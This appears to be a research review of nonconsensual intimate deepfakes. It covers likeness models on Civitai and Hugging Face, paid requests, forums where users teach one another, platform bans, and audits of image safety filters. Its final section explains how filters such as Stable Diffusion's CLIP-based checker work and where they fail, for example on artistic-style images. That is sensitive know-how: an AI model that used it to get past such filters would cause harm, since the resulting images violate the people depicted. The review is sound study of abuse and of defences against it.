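Creators had tagged 6,883 of the 34,439 celebrity models "female" and 99 "male". About four-fifths had neither tag, so Hawkins and colleagues labelled a second set by hand. They took 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, left out rarely used ones, and judged from names and descriptions whether each was meant to reproduce a real person. The paper gives a total of 2,083 likeness models, although its figures for Stable Diffusion and Flux add to 2,081. Either way, 96% depicted women.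 On Civitai, models of women received 98% of the downloads of likeness models.

Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Less prominent people appear further down the list. More than 1,000 models on the full list had a tag for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

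Wagner and Cetinic tried to count how many different people the files depicted. They used software to extract names from the file names, and three language models to guess each person's identity, country, gender and professions. They kept a person only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender, and they merged files that depicted the same person. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were the most common countries.

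The true number of people is probably higher, because this method can only identify people who have a public record. Wei and colleagues found 8,297 names in model descriptions a year earlier, but they didn't filter names this way, so the similar totals don't mean that the number of people stayed the same.

### What a download counts

The celebrity models averaged about 433 downloads each. The top 100, or 0.3% of the models, had 1,432,393 downloads, which was 9.6% of the total. They averaged about 14,300 each, and the rest about 390. For comparison, the thirtieth most downloaded add-on of any kind on Civitai had about 150,000, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Several of the most downloaded add-ons were general tools for adding detail or avoiding badly drawn hands.

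Download counts don't measure how many images people make. Someone who downloads an add-on of an actor may make a thousand pictures with it, or one, or none. Posted images also give little idea of how many others were made. In Wei and colleagues' data, likeness models averaged 582 downloads and 11 posted images, or about one posted image for every 50 downloads. The correlation between a likeness model's downloads and its posted images was 0.34, so differences in downloads account for about 12% of the variation in posted images (the square of 0.34). Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people throughout this period, so people who made them had a reason not to post them there.

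Some people use models without downloading them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of models advertised for uses that platforms prohibit or restrict, found 3,930 such models on two commercial services that run models for their customers. Neither service discloses how much people use these models, and a single hosted model could produce more images than thousands of private copies.

Download counts don't measure the number of victims either, since several models may depict the same person and one model may depict a group. A model downloaded many times may be used only for harmless portraits, and ten downloads of another may be enough to do someone serious harm. These figures also exclude models that people train and keep private. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that statistics on NCII creation can't be obtained from the platforms, and are unlikely to be easy to find elsewhere, because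 people make the images on their own machines.

### Explicit images and explicit models

Wagner and Cetinic also tracked the ratings of 40,630,560 images on Civitai. The share they counted as explicit, meaning anything rated above PG, rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai's five levels are PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX, and PG-13 includes revealing clothing, violence and light gore. Their monthly table doesn't separate PG-13 from the higher levels, so the share that shows nudity or sex is lower than 80% by an unknown amount.

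The same caution probably applies to the rise that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found between October 2023 and April 2024. Wagner and Cetinic's table has almost the same shares for those two months, which suggests that the earlier figures also include PG-13 images.

The monthly share stayed between 45% and 52% from February to September 2023. It was 59% in January 2024, reached 80% in June and then levelled off. The steep rise followed the arrival of the tag-trained model whose labels spread quickly through users' prompts, though the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused it.

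Over the two years, the number of PG images posted per month grew from about 16,000 to 1.1 million, while the number rated above PG grew from about 11,000 to 4.4 million. In a sample of about 40,000 images, an automatic classifier found roughly six women for every man. Of the images of women, 85% were rated above PG, compared with 74% of the images of men.

In the 2023 data, explicit models were far more popular than likeness models. Wei and colleagues compared the platform's flagged models with all the others:

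| Average per model | Flagged explicit | Not flagged explicit | Flagged likeness | Not flagged likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
| Tips, in Civitai's virtual currency | 70 | 37 | 7 | 45 |
| Posted images | 36 | 24 | 11 | 28 |

An explicit model had 3.3 times as many downloads as other models, and a likeness model only 0.38 times as many. Hawkins and colleagues' later sample shows a similar pattern for likeness models, which were 35% of its Flux add-ons on Civitai but received 21% of the downloads. For Stable Diffusion, they were 11% of the add-ons and received 8.5% of the downloads. A likely reason is that a model of one person interests only people who want pictures of that person, while an add-on for a pose or a style is useful for many subjects. Wei and colleagues call likeness models a niche, but add that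 this doesn't reduce the harm they can cause.

Counting explicit models also misses the source of most explicit images. In the same data, 88% of the images the platform flagged as explicit came from models without the explicit flag. About 37% of all explicit images came from these unflagged models and had prompts that OpenAI's text classifier labelled explicit. Roughly half came from unflagged models but had no prompt labelled explicit. Part of that half could be due to missing prompts, since some images have none published, or to the many popular checkpoints that produce nudity without a request for it.

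### What people pay for

Civitai introduced paid requests, which it calls bounties, in 2023. A user describes what they want, adds example images and offers a reward in Buzz, the platform's virtual currency, which sells for a dollar per thousand. Other users compete to fulfill the request. Shortly after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described many requests for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one request was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

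For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62% were for LoRA add-ons, which can be reused, and 30% were for images. Requesters had awarded the reward for 84% of the requests.

The researchers counted a request as explicit if any of its example images was rated R or higher. By this test, 43% of requests were explicit, and 17% had at least one image at the highest level. Some requesters described explicit content in words without attaching an explicit picture, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, read the remaining 2,752 requests. This raised the explicit share to 48%.

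In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues describe explicit requests as "now comprising a majority of all bounties". This is true of the final months but not of the collection as a whole, since the weekly share rose throughout the period and passed half by September 2024. The 43% can't be compared directly with Wagner and Cetinic's 80%, because Ghosh and colleagues left PG-13 out of the explicit category but let a single picture determine the label of a whole request.

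The average reward was $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others, a slight difference given how widely the rewards varied. The total was about $27,000. Ghosh and colleagues treat these amounts as lower bounds because comments on some requests suggest that requesters also paid people unofficially.

### Requests for real people

The team found 323 requests for depictions of real people (6.7% of the total), of which 299 were non-explicit and 24 were explicit. GPT-4.1 picked out the candidates and a person checked each one. For requests with explicit pictures, the model received only the title and description because it would not process such images. It would have missed any of these requests that identified someone only through a photograph, so the count of 24 explicit requests may be too low.

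Of the requests, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men, one targeted a non-binary person, and two targeted several people or an unspecified person. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Women outnumbered men by about nine to one, a smaller imbalance than among downloadable likeness models.

Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages. The notice allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to ask for the request's removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people and 58.3% of the explicit ones (14 of 24), though a few different cases would change the second figure noticeably. About 43 non-explicit requests and 10 explicit ones lacked the notice. Civitai hasn't explained how it decides where the notice appears, which could depend on automatic detection, what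 requesters disclose, or both. The platform prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards.

### A small group of active users

To measure how unevenly users posted requests, Ghosh and colleagues used the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{D}{2m}$$

Here $m$ is the mean number of requests per user, among users who posted at least one. $D$ is the average gap between two users' request counts, taken over all ordered pairs of users, including each user paired with themselves. $G$ is 0 if everyone posts equally often, and it rises toward 1 as a single user accounts for more of the requests. For example, if four users post one, one, one and five requests, $m$ is 2 and $D$ is 1.5, so $G$ is 0.375.

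The coefficient was 0.37 for explicit requests, 0.41 for non-explicit ones and 0.45 for those depicting real people. The most active fifth of requesters posted 49%, 53% and 56% of the requests, respectively. These differences are modest, and only 323 requests depicted real people, so a few prolific users could account for that group's higher coefficient.

People who upload likeness models are at least as unequal. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, an average of 12 each. One user had uploaded 975, while 1,397 had uploaded just one. The other 1,406 had uploaded 93% of the models, or about 23 each. The Gini coefficient is therefore at least 0.47, the value it would have if those 1,406 users had all uploaded the same number.

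Removing the most prolific account would eliminate under 3% of the celebrity models, but reviewing the accounts with more than one such model would cover 96% of those models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat uploaders for this reason. People with a single upload would be harder to find by their behaviour. They may include people who target someone they know, but the records don't show whether they do.

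### Tags, rewards and rankings

The tags that creators choose for their models on Civitai make popular material easier to find. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "woman" on 29% of models. Of those models, 21% also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of the add-ons tagged "man". Even add-ons for an artistic style often had tags such as "female". Wagner and Cetinic suspect a feedback loop, in which creators add popular tags to attract visitors and so make those tags more common. Civitai doesn't disclose how tags affect a model's ranking, so this remains a conjecture.

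Users can also tip creators in Buzz and vote for models to appear in the site's online image generator, and Civitai has ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. Wagner and Cetinic argue that these features reward sensational content. Data on tips from Wei and colleagues support this for explicit models, which received nearly twice as much as others, but not for likeness models, which received only 0.15 times as much. The 34,000 celebrity models in Hawkins and colleagues' study had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents each, so tips alone can't explain why people made them. A place on the leaderboard, private interest or income from elsewhere might be a stronger motive, but none of these studies asked the creators.

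Wang and colleagues found signs of outside income in their 2026 survey. About 5,400 model pages linked to other sites, most commonly paid-access platforms. The links from one group of 668 models went almost entirely to the same two documents: a price list of characters and art styles for future add-ons, and a record of 914 completed commissions. These models mainly offered pornography and characters from existing works, so they provide little evidence about the market for real people's likenesses.

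Wei and colleagues found that model creators who had shared at least three explicit or likeness models had a median follower count 1.5 times that of other creators, and more often linked otherwise separate parts of the network. The two groups differed by only 0.3% on a score that also accounts for how influential a creator's followers are. The comparison didn't adjust for how much each creator had posted, and prolific creators are likely to have more followers whatever they make.

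### Counts made after May 2025

The celebrity models were counted before Civitai promised to remove them. On 27 May 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) updated *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, a summary published by the University of Oxford, to say that all the models in their study would disappear from the site once the new policy took effect. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that about 5,000 of Civitai's likeness models had been re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

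Kamachee and colleagues (December 2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms they associate with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. They acknowledge that a matching term doesn't confirm what a model is for, so the figure is best read as the number of results someone would need to check.

Wang and colleagues made the newest large count, with records up to 31 May 2026. They searched eight platforms using 99 keywords taken from the platforms' own rules, then used a language model to classify what each page's creator was advertising. They found 23,947 models for uses that at least one platform prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters were for sexual content and 38% for material that may infringe intellectual property, with many in both groups. The total includes models for lawful adult content, because a restriction on a single platform was enough for a model to be counted.

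The count also treats each version and each copy as a separate entry. At least 9,760 of the entries were copies of models from other platforms, including 8,318 on a site that indexes files stored elsewhere. Without the labelled copies, 14,187 entries remain. On the indexing site, 997 entries were for models that had been removed from Civitai.

Only 935 of the 23,947 were likeness models, but this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 34,000. Civitai's ban must have removed many likeness models, but a keyword search can also miss a file whose page has only a person's name. Wang and colleagues found just 621 models of all types on Hugging Face, far fewer than the 5,000 likeness models that 404 Media had reported there ten months earlier. Some of those 5,000 may have been deleted since, and the search may have missed others, because about 80% of the Hugging Face collections that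 held archived copies had no description or an empty one. Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. Nobody has repeated the 2024 counts by the same method and published the results, so the size of the decline in public likeness models is unknown.

The survey also put 1,105 entries in a category for minors in sexual contexts. The language model assigned this label based on the entries' pages. In a test on 500 models, about 88% of its labels across all categories matched human judgement. The count is therefore approximate, but it indicates that models with such pages were still publicly accessible in 2026.

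### Inferring purpose from a model's page

Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". These percentages could understate or overstate how many models were meant for sexual images. At the time, Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models of them, so someone who made a model for NCII had good reason to avoid explicit tags. A creator might also add "sexy" to an ordinary portrait model to attract visitors. In Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled set, 257 likeness models also counted as sexual, mainly because they depicted adult performers. Those performers had agreed to appear in their own films, but that doesn't mean they consented to a model that can place them in any scene.

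Other records help only some of the time. 45% of the add-ons that Africa and colleagues surveyed came from training software that recorded little more than the base model, training length and a single trigger word. Uploaders also control the description, so it may be incomplete or false. Detailed training records can reveal methods suited to hiding what an add-on does, and the researchers found the full combination of these methods in only 22 of 13,224 files. This suggests that this form of concealment is rare among files with detailed records, but the researchers could not check the other files in the same way.

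A model's advertised purpose bears some relation to what it produces. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of their models and 18 of the general-purpose models that people had built them from, using prompts from all their categories. Another AI system scored the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The advertised models averaged 3.42 on prompts for their stated purpose, and 3.49 when the prompt included their trigger words. The difference is modest, and the general models could already produce much of the same material.

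Consent is harder to establish than purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any model page they examined. An uploader may have had permission without saying so, and a claim of permission would be hard to check. In Ghosh and colleagues' collection, three requesters said they wanted pictures of themselves. A fourth said the woman in the example images was his wife, but only after other users questioned the request, and the site gave her no way to confirm it.

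## Observation of forums where users teach each other

Forum conversations reveal more about how creators learned to make their models than Civitai model pages, which seldom explain it. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied two forums over the same 165 days, from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They collected 282,154 comments from 4chan, an image forum where people post without an account and are anonymous by default, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for AI-generated sexual content.

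The 4chan comments come from one long-running discussion devoted to making NCII. Users start a new thread whenever the old one reaches the site's length limit. The Reddit communities are more mixed, and much of their material shows fictional characters.

### Labelling 282,154 comments

Two researchers independently read 400 of the 4chan comments, chosen to include many about models and other resources, and added labels until every comment fitted at least one. The labels describe the writer's role, what the comment does and which resources it mentions, and a comment can have several. Teachers give instructions or help people find resources, creators post generated images, requesters ask for images or resources, and socialisers chat and react. Promoters, who advertise commercial services, are more prominent on Reddit. The labels apply to comments rather than people, so someone who explains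 a setting and later posts an image counts once as a teacher and once as a creator.

The researchers then labelled the other comments automatically. Resources usually have recognisable names, so keyword rules were enough. Roles and actions depend on intent, since a comment about training an add-on may be offering help or asking for it. For these, the team trained a language classifier on the hand-labelled comments. They tested both methods on 200 further comments, using the F1 score:

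$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. The scores, which combine the two, were 0.92 for resources, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. A classifier with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.55 would also score 0.68. Medeiros and colleagues report that most errors were missed labels, so they treat their counts as lower bounds. This reasoning doesn't extend to ratios. If the classifier misses more answers than requests, for example, the share of requests answered will come out too low.

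The team chose to study only text. They recorded whether a comment had a file attached but never viewed or stored the image, which spared the researchers from seeing abusive material and avoided copying it. As a result, they couldn't confirm what a picture showed, read instructions posted as an image, or recognise a request that was little more than a photograph.

### Add-ons and prompts

About 12% of the 4chan comments mentioned at least one resource:

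| Resource | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Add-ons | 13,834 | 4.9% |
| Models | 10,009 | 3.5% |
| Prompts | 6,209 | 2.2% |
| Software interfaces | 4,088 | 1.4% |
| Sets of training pictures | 1,869 | 0.7% |
| Commercial undressing services | 284 | 0.1% |

Add-ons came up more than twice as often as prompts. People who want images of a particular celebrity probably find it harder to get a file that reproduces her appearance than a suitable prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's abilities come from its weights and that a prompt only directs them.

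How often people mention something is only a rough guide to its importance. A user who has learned to write prompts can reuse that skill without discussing it again, whereas each new celebrity may require another add-on. The keyword rules can also miss a prompt that someone pastes without calling it one. Mentions are often only passing references. In the 400 hand-labelled comments, the researchers counted 132 passing references to resources, 31 links and 23 sets of instructions. Prompts may matter more in communities that make images of fictional characters, where nobody needs a real person's likeness.

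Add-ons may also become less necessary. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines images and videos on another 4chan board from January to March 2026. It notes that newer methods can work from a single photograph of the target, without a likeness model. Based on a commercial detector's best estimates, two families of open-weight models produced 58% of the wholly synthetic images. A single open-weight model produced two-thirds of the videos.

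### Who teaches, and how often

Teaching appeared in 3,659 comments, or 1.3% of the total, while about 29% of comments posted generated images. Much of the basic instruction is in written guides, which users link to again each time they restart the discussion, so newcomers can begin without asking anyone. The guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined led to 156 add-ons depicting 141 famous women and no men.

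Only 391 people posted under a name, and the ten who drew the most replies and reactions wrote two-thirds of all named comments. Teaching made up 3.7% of their comments, compared with 0.5% for other named users. They also posted far more generated images, so these prominent teachers were mainly prolific image creators who sometimes helped others. Comments that shared a resource averaged 1.16 replies or other reactions, and those that shared generated images averaged 0.95.

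Cui and colleagues found a similar concentration. They identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five abusive items and together accounted for 21% of the 24,105 items in the collection. Seventeen of them also gave practical guidance. Some used their free work to advertise paid commissions.

Others may make these images for status. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, analysed the text of 7,616 4chan posts. The community calls people who make these images "wizards", and the study found 777 mentions of "wizard" or its short form. Some requesters openly offered praise in return for an image.

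### Unanswered requests

Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as fulfilled if someone replied to it with media or a resource. By this measure, 983 of 26,523 requests (3.7%) succeeded. Of the 17,702 requests to generate an image, 62 (0.4%) succeeded. By subtraction, about 10% of the other requests succeeded, so asking for a file or instructions seems to have worked better than asking for a finished picture.

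These rates are probably too low. Cui and colleagues estimated that 22.6% of 16,876 requests were answered, using face recognition to look for abusive images of the same person anywhere in the discussion. This method can find answers that weren't posted as direct replies, but it can also count images posted for other reasons. They studied a board for adult requests, where more people may have been willing to help. Most requests went unanswered in both studies, but the difference between 0.4% and 22.6% is too large to treat either as a general rate.

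Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disappointed requesters may learn to make images themselves or turn to commercial services. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't track what the requesters did next.

The two studies also differ on whom people target. Medeiros and colleagues labelled 6,098 comments as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for private individuals, while Cui and colleagues found that about three-quarters of requests were for people who weren't celebrities. The discussion in the first study centred on celebrities, and a text-only study can easily miss private individuals whose photographs are posted without names.

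### From contact with a teacher to creating images

Of the 391 named users, 172 posted generated images. Seventy-one of them had first appeared in another role, usually as socialisers, and 40 of those 71 (56%) had interacted with a teacher before posting their first image. One user asked how to train an add-on, received a guide and a set of instructions, and later posted a generated image. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that teachers help turn observers into creators.

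The example is good evidence that teaching sometimes works. The 56% figure says much less about how often it makes a difference, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 219 named users who never posted an image had also interacted with a teacher. The conclusion depends heavily on that missing number:

| Hypothetical share of the 219 who had contact | Became creators after contact | Became creators without contact |
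|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 15% |
| 56% | 25% | 24% |

Contact would strongly predict becoming a creator in the first case and would predict almost nothing in the second. Even the first result wouldn't show that teaching was the cause, because people who already intend to make images have more reason to seek out teachers, and frequent posters have more chances both to meet a teacher and to post an image.

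More than 95% of the comments are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow most participants. People who choose a name may be more committed than the rest, and some may have posted images anonymously before adopting one. Others were already creators when data collection began, which is why Medeiros and colleagues say that 56% may be a lower bound. But the true share could also be lower, because nobody knows whether those earlier creators had more or less contact with teachers.

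Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of them from an online community that prohibits NCII. Some started by typing a simple request that worked, while others sought help after a safety filter blocked them. Eleven could already program. A moderator described newcomers who knew nothing about AI and came to learn, and one participant joined such communities because the most skilled people were there. Three participants disclosed having made NCII. Volunteers from active communities aren't typical of all creators, but the interviews show that lawful and abusive creators can learn in the same places.

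### Promotion on Reddit

Medeiros and colleagues searched Reddit posts and comments for the names of about 50 commercial services that produce a fake nude from an uploaded photograph. They found 3,683 that mentioned at least one, or 4.7% of the collection. In a manual check of 400, one was a false match. Two-thirds of the 3,683 contained a referral link, which gives the person who posted it credits when someone else signs up or buys.

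The rewards encourage many people to advertise a little. Promoters posted referral links an average of 2.4 times each, often beneath popular posts that already had such links. Nearly half of the 2,091 replies to the ten most-answered posts with referral links included a link to a service. The researchers suspect that bots wrote some of these replies. The word "consent" appeared in only one of the 3,683 posts and comments.

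Users in the 4chan discussion showed little enthusiasm for such services. About 30% of reactions to links to them were negative, while 90% of reactions to shared add-ons were positive. Add-ons give users more control and don't require credits. The services require almost no skill, so their promoters only need to persuade customers to click.

The method partly explains this contrast. The researchers searched Reddit for advertising because its posts were too varied for their 4chan classifier, so they couldn't measure how much teaching Reddit had. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography*, a study of 390 Reddit posts from August 2024, found that 59.5% discussed how people produce such material. Still, 4chan's most-discussed undressing checkpoint came up about 16 times as often per comment there as in the six Reddit communities, which suggests that 4chan's technical focus is real.

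### Did users move from one site to another?

Mentions of resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's removal of likeness models in May may have pushed sharing onto the forum. In July one user did say that people had been forced to make private replacements. But data collection began after the removal, so the rise can't be compared with earlier levels. The June figure also covers only 22 days, which makes July's total look higher by comparison.

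Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, do have a baseline. They tracked three sites from November 2024 to September 2025, and studied what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April and a major site for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. For each section that hosts NCII, they built a comparison from other sexual sections of the same site:

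$$\text{gap}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_jY_{jt}$$

$Y_t$ is the number of posts in the NCII section in week $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ is the number in another section, $j$. The weights $w_j$ add up to one, and the researchers chose them so that the combined sections matched the NCII section as closely as possible before the two events.

Afterwards, 4chan's board for adult requests averaged 3,294 more posts per week than its comparison. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation as though each of the other boards had been affected instead. The requests board diverged the most of the ten, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with ten boards but still weak evidence. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote.

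The deepfake section of a second site gained 737 posts per week relative to its comparison (p = 0.037). However, the rise began in March, before either event and around the time of a British enforcement deadline. On a third site, the section for AI images grew significantly, but the sections for fakes and celebrities did not.

These results are evidence against a large overall fall in activity on the three sites. They don't show that people moved there from the closed site, because the researchers counted posts and new contributors without tracing individuals. Growing interest in AI images during 2025 could also have widened the gap, since the comparison sections mostly contain other kinds of pornography. Civitai's ban came only weeks after the two events, so the study can't separate its effect from theirs.

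Communities can move elsewhere. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members of a deepfake community went to a new site after Reddit banned their group in 2018. The 4chan discussion moved to another board in November 2025, which ended the data collection. Some of its long-standing members said they kept more extreme images for encrypted group chats, and cited US law as a reason. A fall in public posts could therefore mean less abuse or more of it in private.

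### Where to intervene

Medeiros and colleagues propose action at five points:

- Restrict requests for the resources used to make NCII, and their distribution, in order to disrupt teaching.
- Regulate payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services more strictly.
- Make moderation more consistent across platforms.
- Extend legal liability to requesters, teachers and tool developers, whom US law largely leaves out.
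- Align liability across countries.

They also suggest searching Reddit regularly for links to new services, and warn that overly broad rules could also cause harm. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* likewise recommends acting when people first look for tools, before any image exists.

The case for targeting teachers is weaker than it looks because it relies on the 56% figure. Teaching is rare in the comments, but the guides remain available without a teacher present, and removing one person wouldn't remove the guides. A broad restriction would also affect people who teach the same techniques for lawful work. Rules aimed at instructions for depicting real people without consent would restrict less of that lawful teaching.

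The evidence for acting on commercial services is more direct. In October 2025, the service advertised most on Reddit gave itself the right to end its reward schemes and remove users' credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other services, and the researchers counted mentions rather than images made, so the change may have reduced advertising more than abuse.

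## Tests of safety filters and hosted tools

A website that hosts an image model can use safety filters to check each prompt before generating an image, and each image before showing it to the user. Researchers have measured how often these filters miss explicit images and how often they block harmless ones. In 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined how many demos on Hugging Face use a filter.

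### How filters work

The simplest prompt filter checks for words on a list. A more elaborate one converts the whole prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and checks whether it resembles the embeddings of known unsafe requests. Prompt filters need little computation because they run before any image is generated. But *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the same prompt can lead to a safe or an unsafe image depending on the model and the random seed. Several popular Civitai checkpoints produced nudes from the single word "woman", which no sensible word list would block.

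An image classifier checks the finished picture, so it can catch nudity that nobody requested. Some classifiers, such as NudeNet, were trained on many labelled pictures. Others build on CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits a picture. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, which a small additional network converts into a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags the picture if its score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more explicit images but also flags more harmless ones.

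The filter shipped with Stable Diffusion uses CLIP without the additional network. Its developers left it undocumented, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the design from the public code. The filter holds 17 stored embeddings, each computed from a text that names an unwanted concept. It compares the picture's embedding $v$ with each stored embedding $c_i$:

$$\cos(v,c_i)=\frac{v\cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

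This cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter flags a picture that exceeds any of them. The filter also stores some "special care" concepts. If a picture comes close to one of these, the other thresholds drop. For example, a picture that scores 0.19 would not normally be flagged at a threshold of 0.20, but it would be if a special-care concept lowered the threshold to 0.18. When the filter flags a picture, the software returns a black image.

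Because the filter relies on resemblance, it can confuse similar shapes. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that the filter flagged photographs of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The two other classifiers in the audit passed every picture that showed only food.

People who run a downloaded model can turn its safety filter off. When a hosted service keeps its filter on, some users try to evade it, so error rates measured on ordinary material probably understate how often the filter fails against them.

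It is hard to say whether checking prompts or images works better. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) found that two prompt filters outperformed two image classifiers across a broad range of risks. But one of the prompt filters used a keyword list that the researchers had written to fit their own benchmark, and one of the image classifiers did well on pornography, the risk that matters most here. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested a commercial product, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, on equal numbers of unsafe and clean prompts. Its accuracy averaged only 55.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. That average covers seven kinds of unsafe prompt, so it doesn't measure accuracy on sexual requests alone.

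### Photographs and generated images

Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, so it is unclear how well they work on AI-generated pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, roughly half from a large collection of web images and half from a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand. The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall, are for the sexual category only.

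| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, a general vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP, a general vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V, a general vision-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

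The eighth classifier doesn't cover sexual content. Stable Diffusion's own filter did worse on generated images, which it was meant to check, while the classifier trained on such images did better on them. Qu and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that the filters often missed explicit images in an artistic style but rarely missed realistic nudity in photographs. A small follow-up experiment supported the link between artistic style and missed images. This weakness matters on platforms such as Civitai, where much of the explicit material is illustration.

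These scores are also limited by the labels, which the three researchers often disagreed about. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no classifier can match the labels consistently.

Filters have improved since then. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a public classifier from Freepik, fine-tuned on 100,000 images, and describes it as more accurate than other public detectors, especially on generated pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 400 generated images. OpenAI's moderation service matched the human labels on 89.2% of the images, and Stable Diffusion's filter matched them on 59.0%. The test also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, which put Stable Diffusion's filter at a disadvantage because it was designed mainly for sexual content.

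A safety filter can be right about most of the images it flags and still miss many others. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), 98.2% of the images that OpenAI's service flagged as sexual were sexual according to human labels. This figure is the service's precision, which doesn't show how many sexual images it missed. For self-harm, the service's precision was 93.3%, but it found only 14.9% of the relevant images. The study therefore treats counts from such a cautious classifier as lower bounds.

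Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Google reported an F1 of 64.2% for its ShieldGemma 2 classifier on UnsafeBench's sexual images. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.7% for the same classifier and benchmark, and suggested that the threshold, the instructions given to the model or the exact set of images may explain the difference. A gap of a few points between two filters tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

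These errors also affect studies that use classifiers for measurement, including tests of models whose weights developers have changed to remove explicit content. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a widely used nudity detector by hand on pictures chosen to be easy and still found both missed nudity and false detections.

Leng and colleagues found that the open-weight model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80% of the time on 50 complicated unsafe prompts, and nearly as often when they replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. Across all seven models in the study, OpenAI's service labelled 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. A low rate of unsafe output can therefore mean that a model failed to understand the request, so a more capable model may look more dangerous because it understands what was asked.

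### False alarms on pictures of women

Leu and colleagues tested three classifiers on photographs that contained nothing explicit, so every flag was a mistake. The pictures came from Google Conceptual Captions, a loosely filtered collection of web images, and from MSCOCO, a research collection of everyday scenes. These are the shares that each classifier wrongly flagged:

| Classifier | Web images: women | Web images: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
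|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a trained network | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| A conventional image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each score. For the CLIP classifier with a trained network, these were mainly faces. In one picture, a woman's face had the most influence even though a man beside her was showing much more skin. A likely explanation is that the classifier's explicit training images contained many more women than men, so it learned to associate female faces with explicit content.

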